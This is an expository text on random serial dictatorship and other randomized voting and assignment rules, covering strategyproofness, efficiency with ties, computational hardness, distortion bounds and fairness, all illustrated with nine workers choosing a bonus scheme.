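The theorems about random dictatorship assume that there are at least three options and that voters could have any preferences over them. An organiser who knows that one of these assumptions doesn't hold can sometimes use an efficient rule that makes honesty the best strategy without picking a voter at random.

With only two options, majority rule is strategyproof, and so is a rule that changes the status quo only if two-thirds of the voters agree. This holds only if the two options don't depend on an earlier vote by the same people. If the workers first voted on which two schemes should reach a final round, supporters of P might vote for whichever rival P could most easily beat.

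So a researcher who asks about a single pair of schemes doesn't need a random draw to make honesty a dominant strategy. But the draw gives every ballot a 1/9 chance of deciding the outcome, whereas under majority rule a worker's ballot affects the outcome only if the other eight split four to four.

Choosing the median vote also makes honesty the best strategy when the options lie along a line and preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the workers are deciding what percentage of the bonus to pay as a piece rate, and their ideals are 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The organiser chooses the median, which is 30. The worker who wants 60 can't raise the median by asking for 100, and would lower it by asking for less than 30. If the organiser used the average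 instead, that worker could raise it from 40 to about 44 by asking for 100.

The original three schemes also fit this pattern, since no worker ranks F last when the schemes are ordered P, F, T. Four of the nine workers rank P first, two rank F first and three rank T first. The fifth first choice in that order is F, so the median rule would be certain to select F, the Condorcet winner.

But the organiser would have to know in advance that nobody could rank F last, which seems doubtful. A worker who wants pay to depend on performance might well rank the schemes P, T, F. Suppose four workers, including this one, vote for P, one votes for F and four vote for T. The median is F, but this worker can move it to T, which they prefer, by voting for T instead. The median rule also may not reward honesty when a decision has several dimensions and a voter's ideal on one depends on what happens on another.

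Approval voting, in which voters mark any number of options and the option with the most marks wins, is strategyproof if every voter likes some options equally and dislikes the rest equally. Marking a disliked option can only help it win, and leaving out a liked one can only hurt it, so each voter should mark exactly the options they like. This argument fails for a voter with three levels of preference. A worker who loves P, can accept F and hates T should mark F if T is the main threat, but not if the contest is between P and F.

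Finally, the organiser can use payments. Each worker states what each scheme is worth to them in dollars, and the organiser carries out the scheme with the highest total. Each worker then pays whatever their presence costs the others. Suppose the workers state the following values.

| Workers | P | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10 | $4 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $4 | $10 |
| 2 | $2 | $10 | $0 |
| Total | $44 | $48 | $30 |

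F wins. If either of F's two keenest supporters had not taken part, P would have won by $42 to $38, so each of those two workers pays the $4 difference. Nobody else pays. A P supporter could exaggerate enough to make P win, but would then pay $10, because the other eight workers together value F at $44 and P at $34. P is worth $6 more than F to this worker, so the lie would cost them $4 overall.

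Payments encourage honesty where ratings don't, because a voter who exaggerates has to pay for it. The method works only if a dollar is worth the same to a worker whichever scheme wins, and if workers can afford to pay. The money must also leave the group, because if the organiser shared the $8 among the workers, they would have a reason to misstate their values to make one another pay more.

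## What changes when voters are indifferent between options?

RSD specifies what to do when a voter likes two options equally well, which random dictatorship does not. Suppose only three workers vote on the bonus. Ana likes the flat bonus (F) and the piece rate (P) equally and likes the top prize (T) least. Ben ranks the schemes P, T, F, and Cleo ranks them T, F, P. The organiser can put the three workers in six orders.

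| Order | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana strikes out T, then Ben picks P over F | P |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | Ana strikes out T, then Cleo picks F over P | F |
| Ben first (two orders) | Ben picks P | P |
| Cleo first (two orders) | Cleo picks T | T |

P wins in three orders, T in two and F in one, so the lottery is P 1/2, T 1/3 and F 1/6.

F can win only because Cleo ranks it above P. Under random dictatorship only a voter's first choice matters, but here Cleo's second choice decides the outcome in one order out of six. If she ranked P above F, P would win with probability 2/3. She would be worse off, because P is the scheme she likes least.

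### Honesty with ties

When every voter has a single favourite, only one voter affects the outcome of each draw. Several can affect it when there are ties, so the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy needs an extra step. The proof starts with one voter and one particular order.

1. When the voter's turn comes, the earlier voters have left a certain set of options. The voter's own ballot had no influence on that set.
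2. An honest voter keeps the options they like best in the set. Later voters can only choose among these, so the voter ends up with one of their best available options.
3. After a false ballot, the outcome still comes from the same set, so it can't be better than that.

This holds in every order, and a voter's ballot doesn't affect which order the organiser draws, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. Eberl's *Random Serial Dictatorship* gives the argument in a form that a computer can check.

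Eberl also proved that RSD is ex post efficient. Suppose F survives to the end, and everyone likes P at least as much as F. Any voter who kept F would also have kept P, so P survives too. Every voter likes all the survivors equally, so P can't be better than F for anyone.

However, the rule gives Ana no reason to report her tie. If she claims to prefer F to P, or P to F, she still gets one of her two favourites with probability 2/3, the same as when she is honest. A researcher who uses RSD to elicit preferences can expect it to discourage Ana from putting T first, but not to help distinguish a real tie from a slight preference.

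If the organiser asks for a single favourite, Ana has to make up a preference. If she writes F, each scheme has a 1/3 chance of winning. If she writes P, then P has a 2/3 chance and T has a 1/3 chance. Her arbitrary choice therefore makes a difference that Ben and Cleo care a great deal about.

The result can also be inefficient. Suppose Ben and Cleo both rank P first, and Ana happens to write F. Then F wins a third of the time, although P would be just as good for Ana and better for the other two. RSD would choose P every time. For this reason, Aziz says in *Maximal Recursive Rule* that random dictatorship needs reformulating once voters can report ties.

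### A new kind of waste

If every voter has a single favourite, no other lottery stochastically dominates the one from random dictatorship for everybody. Such a lottery would have to give each voter's favourite at least as high a chance as before. Those chances already add up to one, so it would have to be the same lottery. (A compromise can still suit everyone better if their utilities happen to favour it.)

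This argument fails when there are ties, because a voter then cares about the combined chance of several favourites. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) found the resulting waste in the assignment problem in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*. A slightly simplified version of their example has four students and four rooms. Two students rank the rooms a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, c, d.

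Under RSD, the first two students to pick always take a and b. A student who likes a best picks first with probability 1/4 and takes a. With probability 2/12, they pick second after someone who took b, and still get a. With probability 1/12, they pick second after the other student who likes a best, and have to take b.

| Each student's chance of | First choice | Second choice | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
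| RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A better lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The organiser can produce the better lottery by tossing a coin to decide which of the two students who like a best gets it, tossing another for b, and dividing c and d at random between the two losers. All four students prefer this lottery, whatever their utilities, because it replaces some of their chance of a second choice with a chance of a first choice.

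RSD can be ex post efficient and still waste probability, because the waste isn't visible in the result of a single draw. Suppose the two students who prefer a pick first, so one gets a and the other gets b. The second would like to swap, but the first would not. In a different draw, the two students who prefer b pick first, and the second of them gets a. Before the draw, these two second pickers would both gain by trading their chances of a and b. After the draw, whichever of them is disappointed has nobody to trade with.

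*Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2018) reproduces the original example, in which the second pair of students also prefer d to c. RSD then wastes probability on the last two rooms as well. Each student has a 5/12 chance of getting their first choice and a 5/12 chance of getting their third, when both chances could have been 1/2.

When students vote on how to divide up rooms, each is indifferent between all the assignments that give them the same room, since they care only about their own. The same waste can also occur when a group makes one shared decision, as in an example from Brandl and colleagues with four voters and four options.

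| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c equally, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d equally, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

RSD gives a and b a 5/12 chance each, and c and d a 1/12 chance each. Option c wins only when voter 1 comes first and voter 4 second, and d wins only when voter 2 comes first and voter 3 second. A coin toss between a and b would be better for all four voters. Voter 1 is indifferent between a and c, and prefers b to d. Voter 3 prefers a to d and b to c. The same reasoning applies to voters 2 and 4.

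In this example, RSD misplaces a sixth of the probability. The rankings fit together unusually neatly, so the example doesn't show that this kind of waste is common.

### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the probabilistic serial rule, which assigns items without this waste. Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, describe it as people eating the items. Everyone starts eating their favourite item at the same speed. When an item runs out, the people eating it move on to their favourite among those left. Each person's probability of receiving an item is the share of it they ate. There is always a lottery over complete allocations that gives everyone these probabilities.

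With the four students, two eat a and two eat b, so each gets half of their favourite room. All four then share c, and then d, getting a quarter of each. This is the better lottery in the table above. No other lottery ever dominates the rule's result for everybody, and nobody ever prefers another person's lottery to their own.

People can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose three students rank three rooms in the orders a, c, b; a, b, c; and b, a, c. If everyone is honest, the third student eats half of b alone while the other two finish a. The second and third students then split the rest of b, so the third ends up with a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c.

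If the third student claims to like a best, all three students split a equally, and the second and third then split b equally. The third student now gets b with probability 1/2, a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6. Suppose this student values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0. The lie raises their expected utility from 0.75 to 0.80 because it reduces their chance of getting c.

Under RSD, the third student would get b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6 if honest, and could not do better by lying. The second student would do worse than under the other rule, with a 1/3 chance of c instead of 1/4. Hosseini and colleagues use these rankings to show that sometimes neither rule's lottery dominates the other's, so we can't judge how the rules compare in general from the wasted probability in the four-student example.

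The probabilistic serial rule is still weakly strategyproof when there are at least as many people as items, meaning that no lie gives a lottery that dominates the honest one. A lie that benefits one person would therefore be a bad choice for someone with the same ranking but certain other utilities. With more items than people, even this weaker protection can fail.

The choice between RSD and probabilistic serial matters less when there are many copies of each item, as with places at large schools. Hosseini and colleagues describe theoretical work by Che and Kojima in which the waste under RSD and the gains from lying under probabilistic serial both vanish as the number of copies grows. They also cite a study of New York City school places in which many students would have had a better lottery under probabilistic serial, but the difference was small. These findings offer little reassurance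 to a group voting on a single shared decision, because it has no equivalent of extra school places.

Probabilistic serial doesn't apply directly to the bonus vote either, because it gives each person a separate portion, while the workers will all get the same scheme. Aziz proposed the maximal recursive rule for voting with ties. Each voter has one vote, which goes to the one of their favourites that the largest number of voters rank first, or is split equally if several tie. The rule then divides the probability within any groups of options that remain tied.

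For the three workers, Ana's vote goes to P because Ben also puts it first. P then has a 2/3 chance of winning, T has a 1/3 chance and F has none. But Cleo can gain by claiming that F is her favourite. That makes F as popular as P, so Ana's vote splits between them and each has a 1/2 chance. Cleo gives up a 1/3 chance of T for a 1/2 chance of F, which benefits her if she values P at zero and F at more than two-thirds of T. Aziz proved that voters can't gain by lying if they care first about the chance of getting a favourite, and consider lower choices only when that chance is the same. This result doesn't cover Cleo, because she would accept a lower chance of T for a high enough chance of F.

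### Why no extension fixes everything

Brandl and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond RSD. They considered rules that agree with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite, and that treat all voters alike and all options alike. With at least four voters and at least four options, no such rule can be strategyproof, even in the same weaker sense, while always choosing a lottery that no other lottery dominates for everybody.

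The proof works through thirteen sets of ballots that mostly differ from one another by a single ballot. In the first, the preferences are so symmetric that the rule must choose a or b with equal probability. The honesty requirement limits how much the lottery's probabilities can change each time a voter changes their ballot. In the last set, the voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | Ranking |
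|---|---|
| 1 | c, then a and b equally, then d |
| 2 | b, then a and c equally, then d |
| 3 | a, then d, then b and c equally |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Everyone has a single favourite, so the rule must follow random dictatorship and choose b with probability 1/2 and a and c with probability 1/4 each. But if voter 4 reports liking b and c equally, the earlier steps show that it must choose b and c with probability 1/2 each. The false tie moves a's 1/4 chance to c, which voter 4 prefers to a, so voter 4 gets a better lottery under any utility scale that fits their ranking.

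An organiser who wants to keep the other conditions must therefore accept either some waste or some lies that benefit the voters who tell them. RSD allows some waste but gives voters no reason to lie. Dropping the link with random dictatorship doesn't remove this choice. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) used a computer to prove a more general result that doesn't require the link.

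The assignment problem has similar limits. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more people, no strategyproof rule that gives the same lottery to people with the same ranking can avoid waste. The loss is even greater if nobody may envy anyone else's lottery. Suppose n students each have a different favourite room, so they could all get their favourites. Basteck and Ehlers proved that if a strategyproof rule without envy never leaves a student without a room while a room is empty, it can't guarantee each student their favourite with a probability above 2/n. With ten students, that is 1/5, while RSD would give all ten their favourite for certain. This trade-off doesn't arise in voting, because everyone shares the same outcome.

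### Is RSD the only rule of its kind?

Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters have strict rankings, random dictatorship is the only rule that rewards honest votes, is ex post efficient and treats voters equally. Economists spent more than two decades trying to find out whether only RSD has these three properties in the assignment problem, where ties are unavoidable. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that this is true for three people and three items.

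Bade (2018), in *Random Serial Dictatorship*, showed that many rules that look different produce the same lottery as RSD when people are assigned to the roles in them at random. This holds for any rule that doesn't use chance and is efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy. A rule without chance might, for example, have each person own a house and let them trade. Non-bossy means that nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves.

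Bade changes the original rule in small steps, for example by merging two people's holdings, until it becomes a serial dictatorship. At each step, she matches every way of assigning roles under the old rule with one that gives the same allocation under the new rule, so each allocation keeps the same probability. In the simplest cases, this means swapping two people's roles. The result extends Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez's theorem about trading from random endowments, but it doesn't cover lotteries that can't be produced by shuffling roles.

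Brandt, Greger and Romen tried to settle the general question with linear algebra in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023). They wrote somewhat weakened versions of the three properties as equations, in which the unknowns are each person's chance of getting each item under every set of rankings. If the equations have only one solution, RSD is the only rule that satisfies them. There are 1,944 unknowns with three people and more than five million with four. An early version of the paper reported a computer proof for up to five people, but the researchers withdrew the proof because they doubted that their program was correct.

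The claim turned out to be wrong for five. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, constructed other rules with all three properties for any case with at least five people and five items. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, then showed that the three properties single out RSD in only two cases: when there are at most three people, with any number of items, and when there are exactly four people and four items. This result assumes that everyone would rather have any item than nothing.

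Ben Zaquen and Holzman built their alternatives from a rule that gives RSD when its roles are shuffled. They altered the rule slightly, and only for certain sets of rankings, so that it stayed efficient and voters still gained nothing by lying. Then they shuffled the roles. The resulting rules weaken the claim that RSD is the only option, but they give an organiser no obvious reason to choose them over RSD.

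Two other sets of properties do single out RSD for any number of people. In *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, Pycia and Troyan (2024) replaced strategyproofness with a stronger condition, that each person has an obviously dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person could first deviate from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating. A student choosing from the remaining rooms can easily see that taking their favourite meets this condition, because they get that room, and any other choice gets them a worse one. Pycia and Troyan proved that, when there are equal numbers of people and items, RSD is the only efficient rule with this property that also treats people symmetrically.

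The same reasoning works for a vote if the voters take turns narrowing the list. Once Ana has struck out T, every scheme left is one of her favourites. The reasoning doesn't work if the organiser collects all the ballots in advance, because Ana must then consider what the others might have left her. Basteck (2025) makes this point about assignment in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* and gives the example of Amsterdam, which collects rankings before assigning students to secondary schools.

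Basteck showed that RSD is the only assignment rule that satisfies ex post efficiency, equal treatment and probabilistic monotonicity, a result that also applies when people submit rankings in advance. Probabilistic monotonicity, which replaces strategyproofness, requires that if everyone's rankings change so that a particular allocation moves up or stays level for each person, the chance of that allocation does not fall. For voters with strict rankings over every outcome, it is equivalent to strategyproofness, so Basteck's result is a close counterpart of Gibbard's.

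These uniqueness results don't cover a vote like Ana's, where voters can tie any options they like. In the assignment problem, people are indifferent between two assignments exactly when they receive the same item in both. An organiser of a vote like Ana's can defend RSD because voters can't gain by lying and the outcome is ex post efficient, but can't cite these theorems to claim that it is the only such rule.

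### Why the exact odds are hard to compute

Running RSD is easy even with thousands of voters, because the organiser shuffles them once and goes down the list. If nobody has a tie for first place, working out each option's exact probability beforehand only requires counting first choices. With ties, the obvious method is to go through every order of the voters, and 20 voters can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

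Aziz and colleagues proved that computing each option's probability of winning is #P-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general solution. So there is probably no fast method for computing these probabilities. The proof holds even if each voter only divides the options into those they like and those they dislike.

The proof shows that a fast method for computing RSD's probabilities would also solve a known hard problem. Suppose some voters each dislike a few options and like all the rest equally, including option a. One further voter dislikes only a. Option a can win only if the voters who come before that voter have already ruled out all the other options. To find a's probability, we therefore have to count the groups of voters whose dislikes together cover all the other options, and counting such groups is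 #P-complete. With a fast method, we could add more voters who dislike only a, one at a time, compute a's probability each time, and use the results to work out the number of groups of every size.

Checking whether an option has any chance at all is much easier. The organiser looks for a voter who has the option among their favourites, lets that voter narrow the list, and repeats this with the remaining voters and options. If at some point every remaining voter would strike the option out, it can't win in any order. It doesn't matter which suitable voter goes first, because moving such a voter forward never eliminates the option if it would otherwise have won. The check is harder for assignment, where Brandt, Greger and Romen report that deciding whether a particular person has any chance of getting a particular item is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for that either.

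An organiser who wants to tell voters each option's chance of winning can estimate it by simulating the draw. With 10,000 random orders, each estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability.

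## How good and how fair are the decisions it produces?

Suppose each of the nine workers values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.8 and their third at 0. Nobody ranks the flat bonus (F) last, so choosing it would give two workers 1 and the other seven 0.8, a total of 7.6. The total would be 5.6 for the piece rate (P) and 3 for the top prize (T). Random dictatorship picks P with probability 4/9, T with probability 3/9 and F with probability 2/9, so the expected total is about 5.18, or 68% of F's total.

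All three groups of workers share the loss.

| Workers | Expected utility under random dictatorship | Utility if F is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 who rank P first | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3 who rank T first | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 2 who rank F first | 0.58 | 1.00 |

So before the draw, when nobody knows who will be lucky, every worker would be better off if the organiser threw away the ballots and carried out F. This is consistent with random dictatorship being ex post efficient, because that result concerns the option that the draw selects. Once the draw has selected an option, changing to F would hurt some workers. If the draw selects P, it would hurt the four who have their favourite scheme, and if the draw selects T, it would hurt three.

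Stochastic dominance doesn't reveal the gain either. For a worker who ranks P first, making F certain removes a 3/9 chance of the worst scheme but also a 4/9 chance of the best one. The worker gains only if they value F at more than 4/7, or about 0.57. For a worker who ranks T first, the threshold is 3/7. If second choices were worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, the four P supporters would prefer the draw, but the rankings would be the same. An organiser who sees only rankings therefore can't tell whether everyone would welcome the compromise.

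The value of 0.8 also makes F look particularly good. If second choices were worth only 0.1, F would give a total of 2.7, and random dictatorship would give an expected total of about 3.5. The two totals are equal when a second choice is worth about 0.27.

### Why the workers can't easily agree on the compromise

The nine workers could make F certain by all writing F, but seven of them would each gain by breaking the agreement. If a P supporter writes P while the other eight write F, a 1/9 chance moves from F, their second choice, to P, and they gain about 0.022. A T supporter can gain the same amount by writing T. If all seven do this, they return to the honest result, which is worse for each of them than a certain F. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

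The agreement can work with as few as two workers. When a T supporter writes F instead of T, they lose 0.022, but each P supporter gains 0.089, because a ninth of the probability moves from a scheme worth 0 to them to one worth 0.8. A P supporter who writes F gives each T supporter the same gain. So although honesty is a dominant strategy for each worker alone, a T supporter and a P supporter who trust each other can each gain about 0.067 by both writing F.

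Secret ballots make such deals hard to keep, because workers can't check each other's votes. This helps a researcher who wants to know people's real favourites. If all nine workers kept to the agreement, the researcher would count nine votes for F and miss that only two workers like it best. But secrecy may well prevent the workers from reaching the best decision available to them.

### The worst case when costs are distances

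An organiser doesn't usually know the voters' utilities, so researchers in computational social choice measure how badly a rule could do. This measure, called distortion, compares the rule's expected result with the best option, using the utilities or costs that fit the voters' rankings but make the rule perform worst. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option.

Random dictatorship does fairly well in the metric model, which treats voters and options as points in a space. The farther a voter is from the chosen option, the worse the result is for them, as when residents choose a site for a library and each wants it close to home. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved that the expected total distance under random dictatorship is at most 3 − 2/n times the lowest possible total, where n is the number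 of voters. This limit is 2.78 for nine voters and approaches 3 as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes only that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

1. Let X be the best site, and take a voter whose favourite is Y. The voter is at least as close to Y as to X, so their distance from X must be at least half the distance between the two sites.
2. If Y wins instead of X, the people who rank Y first lose nothing. Everyone else's cost rises by at most the distance between X and Y, and there are at most n − 1 such people.
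3. Y's chance of winning is its number of supporters divided by n. Now add the distances between X and each voter's favourite. The expected extra cost is at most (n − 1)/n times this sum, and by step 1 the total cost of X is at least half of it. The extra cost is therefore at most 2(n − 1)/n times the cost of X, and adding the cost of X itself gives 3 − 2/n.

No better limit holds for every group. Suppose sites X and Y are a mile apart. Eight residents live at X, and the ninth lives almost halfway between the sites but very slightly closer to Y. The residents' total distance is about 0.5 miles to X and 8.5 miles to Y. A majority vote would choose X, but random dictatorship picks Y one time in nine, so its expected total is about 1.39 miles, or 2.78 times the best possible total.

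Anshelevich and Postl's full result gives a slightly lower limit when no option has exactly one first choice. If every option that anyone ranks first has at least w first choices, the limit is 3 − 2w/n. The limit also falls when voters clearly prefer their favourite to their second choice. It is below 2.5 if each voter's favourite is at most half as far away as their second choice, and below 2 if every voter is at the same point as their favourite, as may happen when a committee elects one of its own members to lead it.

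The table shows how these limits compare with those for other rules.

| Type of rule | Distortion in the metric model |
|---|---|
| Rules without chance | The best possible is 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n |
| Strategyproof rules that use rankings and chance | None can guarantee less than 7/3, or about 2.33 |
| All rules that use rankings and chance | The best known is at most 2.1248, and none can guarantee less than 2.1126 |

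The last row comes from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which also explains why a rule without chance can't guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose two voters disagree about two options, and one voter lives exactly at their favourite while the other lives almost halfway between the two. The voters' total distance to the second voter's favourite is three times their total distance to the first's, and the rankings don't show which voter is which. A coin toss would reduce the expected ratio to 2.

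*On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a distortion below 7/3. The rule with a distortion of 2.1248 must therefore reward some dishonest rankings. These results don't show whether a strategyproof rule can get close to 7/3 in every space, so it is uncertain how much distortion the requirement of strategyproofness adds. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) reports that no rule using only first-choice counts can guarantee a distortion below 3 − 2/m with m options, so with many options random dictatorship is close to the best that such ballots allow.

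Lower distortion is possible when the options lie along a line. Feldman and colleagues proposed putting the votes in order and drawing one at random, with a higher chance for votes near the middle. This "spike" rule is strategyproof and has a distortion of 2, compared with 3 for always choosing the median vote. Favouring the middle makes an extreme option less likely without relying entirely on the median vote. Like the median rule, the spike rule requires the organiser to know the order of the options in advance.

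Cai and colleagues see low distortion as evidence that a rule avoids unreasonable choices in a very wide range of cases, though they don't claim that real voters and options occupy points in a particular space. That seems fair, but the range doesn't include the nine workers described above. If a worker's cost is 1 minus their utility, a T supporter is at T and 0.2 from F, so T and F can be at most 0.2 apart. A P supporter is also 0.2 from F, so they can be at most 0.4 from T, but the example gives that worker a cost of 1 for T. With these costs, random dictatorship is about 2.73 times as costly as F, which is above the limit of 2.56 that the metric model would give for these ballots.

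### The worst case when costs are not distances

Without the assumption about distances, the guarantees are much weaker. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) gave every voter's favourite a value of 1 and their last choice a value of 0, as in the bonus example. With three options and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees only about half of the best possible total. For a case close to this limit, suppose half the voters rank P, F, T, the other half rank T, F, P, and everyone values F at 0.99. Everyone likes F almost as much as their favourite, but the draw never picks it because no one ranks it first.

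Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen showed that the best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of the best total in large groups with three options. A simple way to give compromises a better chance is to draw a voter and then toss a coin between that voter's top two choices. Voters have no reason to lie, because the best they can get when drawn is a coin toss between the two options they like most. For the nine workers, this rule gives P a 1/3 chance, F 1/2 and T 1/6. The expected total rises from 5.18 under random dictatorship to 6.17, and all nine workers are better off.

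The drawback is that when all the workers rank P first and F second, the coin still picks F half the time. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient, so it never picks an option when everyone prefers another. But for the original nine workers, requiring ex post efficiency rules out a strategyproof rule that all of them would prefer.

The problem grows with the number of options, m. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the share of the best total that random dictatorship can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/m. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, the guaranteed share must shrink at least as fast as 1/m^(2/3) under any strategyproof ranking rule. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategyproof rule that achieves this rate. Half the time it picks any option at random, and otherwise it draws a voter and picks randomly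 from that voter's top m^(1/3) choices (the top three if there are 27 options).

Some researchers instead make each voter's utilities add up to 1. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that random dictatorship's distortion then grows in proportion to m^1.5, while the best possible distortion grows with the square root of m. If the number of options quadruples, random dictatorship's distortion becomes about eight times as large, while the best possible only doubles. Ebadian and colleagues show that a strategyproof method can avoid most of this gap. The harmonic rule comes within a slowly growing factor of the best possible distortion because it also gives some chance to options that voters rank below first.

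*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that voters are more likely to rank an option highly the more they value it, but sometimes make mistakes. Under that assumption, random dictatorship's distortion can still be close to m, the number of options. All these figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much an ordinary group would lose. They are still a reason to keep the list of options short if the group will be bound by the result.

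### Majority rule, plurality and maximal lotteries

With only two options, honest voting is a dominant strategy under majority rule, and the option that more people prefer wins. Random dictatorship gives the less popular option a chance of winning in proportion to its support, so it will sometimes choose an option that a large majority opposes. An organiser who mainly wants a popular choice between two options has little reason to use random dictatorship.

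With three or more options, the majority may have no consistent preference. *Maximal lotteries* deal with this by using chance only when necessary. Frank (2026) defines them in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* through a game in which two players each choose an option. A player's payoff is the share of voters who prefer their option minus the share who prefer the other player's. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no opponent can beat on average. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, it wins for certain, so this rule would choose F for the nine workers.

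Suppose instead that four workers rank P, F, T, three rank F, T, P and two rank T, P, F. P beats F by six votes to three, F beats T by seven to two, and T beats P by five to four. No option beats both of the others, so the maximal lottery picks by chance, giving P a probability of 5/9, T 3/9 and F 1/9. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. P is the most likely winner because the margin between F and T is the largest.

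Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, proved that a version of maximal lotteries never chooses a lottery that another lottery stochastically dominates for everybody, even when voters rank some options equally. RSD lacks this property when there are ties. But maximal lotteries protect honesty only weakly, so a voter can sometimes get a better lottery by lying.

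For example, suppose four workers rank P, F, T, four rank T, F, P and one ranks F, P, T. F beats each of the other schemes by five votes to four, so it wins for certain. If one P supporter instead ranks them P, T, F, then T beats F by five to four, and the majorities form a cycle in which every margin is one vote. Each scheme then has a 1/3 chance of winning. The liar gains if they value F at less than 0.5 and loses if they value it at 0.8. So a worker has to predict how the others will vote and decide how much risk to accept, which is what random dictatorship was meant to avoid.

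The table assumes that nobody has ties and that everyone votes honestly.

| Rule | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Does a Condorcet winner always win? | Expected total for the original nine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | 5.6 |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No | 5.18 |
| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes | 7.6 |

All three rules in the table are ex post efficient in this setting, unlike randomised Copeland.

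The figure for plurality is hard to interpret because the three T supporters could raise the total to 7.6 by voting tactically for F. Dishonest ballots therefore don't always make a group's decision worse.

A Condorcet winner doesn't always give the highest total utility. If second choices are worth only 0.1, P gives a total of 4.2, while F, the Condorcet winner, gives 2.7. In the metric model, a Condorcet winner's total distance from voters can be up to three times that of the best option, and Cai and colleagues report the same limit of 3 for maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship has about the same limit, so the worst case gives little reason to prefer either rule. The stronger argument for maximal lotteries is that they find broadly acceptable compromises such as F.

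### Equal chances and unequal results

Random dictatorship protects minorities in one respect, because each option's chance of winning is proportional to its first-choice support. Suppose five workers always vote one way and four always vote the other. Majority rule would give the five their way every time. If the nine instead drew a voter at random for each of 90 decisions, the four could expect to get their way about 40 times.

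Ebadian and colleagues discuss a more general test of proportional treatment, called the core. It asks whether any group with, say, a third of the voters could give its members a better result than the rule does by assigning just a third of the probability. Random dictatorship passes if "better" means stochastic dominance, because the group's own ballots already put its whole share of probability on its members' favourites. But it can fail if "better" means higher expected utility. For example, the nine workers together control all the probability, and each would have higher expected utility if they put it all on F.

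Proportional chances also protect against some attempts to manipulate the result by changing the list of options. Suppose a manager adds a second piece-rate scheme, almost identical to the first, and the four P supporters split evenly between the two. Under plurality rule, T would win with three votes, although six workers rank it last among the original schemes. Under random dictatorship, the two piece rates together would still have a 4/9 chance of being chosen.

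Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, prove that adding an option never raises another option's chance under random dictatorship. Maximal lotteries lack this property. In the paper's example, an option with no chance in a two-way vote gets a 1/3 chance when a third option creates a majority cycle. Someone who wanted the losing option could have a reason to propose a third option they didn't want.

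The same proportionality gives very unpopular ideas a chance of winning. If one of nine workers proposes to take the whole bonus, that scheme has a 1/9 chance. Ex post efficiency does not rule it out, because the scheme is the best possible one for the worker who proposed it. A larger group helps only if such votes become a smaller share of the total. If 5% of voters each write down a different terrible idea, there is a 5% chance that some terrible idea wins, whether there are 100 voters or 10,000. An organiser can reduce this risk by screening the options beforehand.

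Random serial dictatorship can also hurt minorities. Suppose 10% of a group would vote to harm a small minority and the other 90% would vote against it. Majority rule would block the proposal, but under random serial dictatorship it would pass one time in ten. Proportional chances help a minority that wants a turn to decide, but they are dangerous to one that mainly needs protection from others.

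The workers' expected utilities are fairly equal before the draw, between 0.51 and 0.62, but the results are much less equal. The three T supporters get 0 if P wins, and the other six get 0 if T wins. So there is a 7/9 chance that at least three workers end up with a scheme that is worthless to them, while under F nobody would get less than 0.8. Whether an equal chance beforehand makes up for this is a moral question outside the scope of the theorems. The answer probably depends on the stakes, since people who would happily draw lots to choose a restaurant may reasonably refuse to do so to set their pay.

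### Does it leave too much to chance?

Gibbard objected in 1973 that a random ballot leaves too much to chance. If 90% of a group wants one option and 10% wants another, the option that 90% oppose has a one in ten chance of winning. Many people would find that result hard to accept, however fair the draw was.

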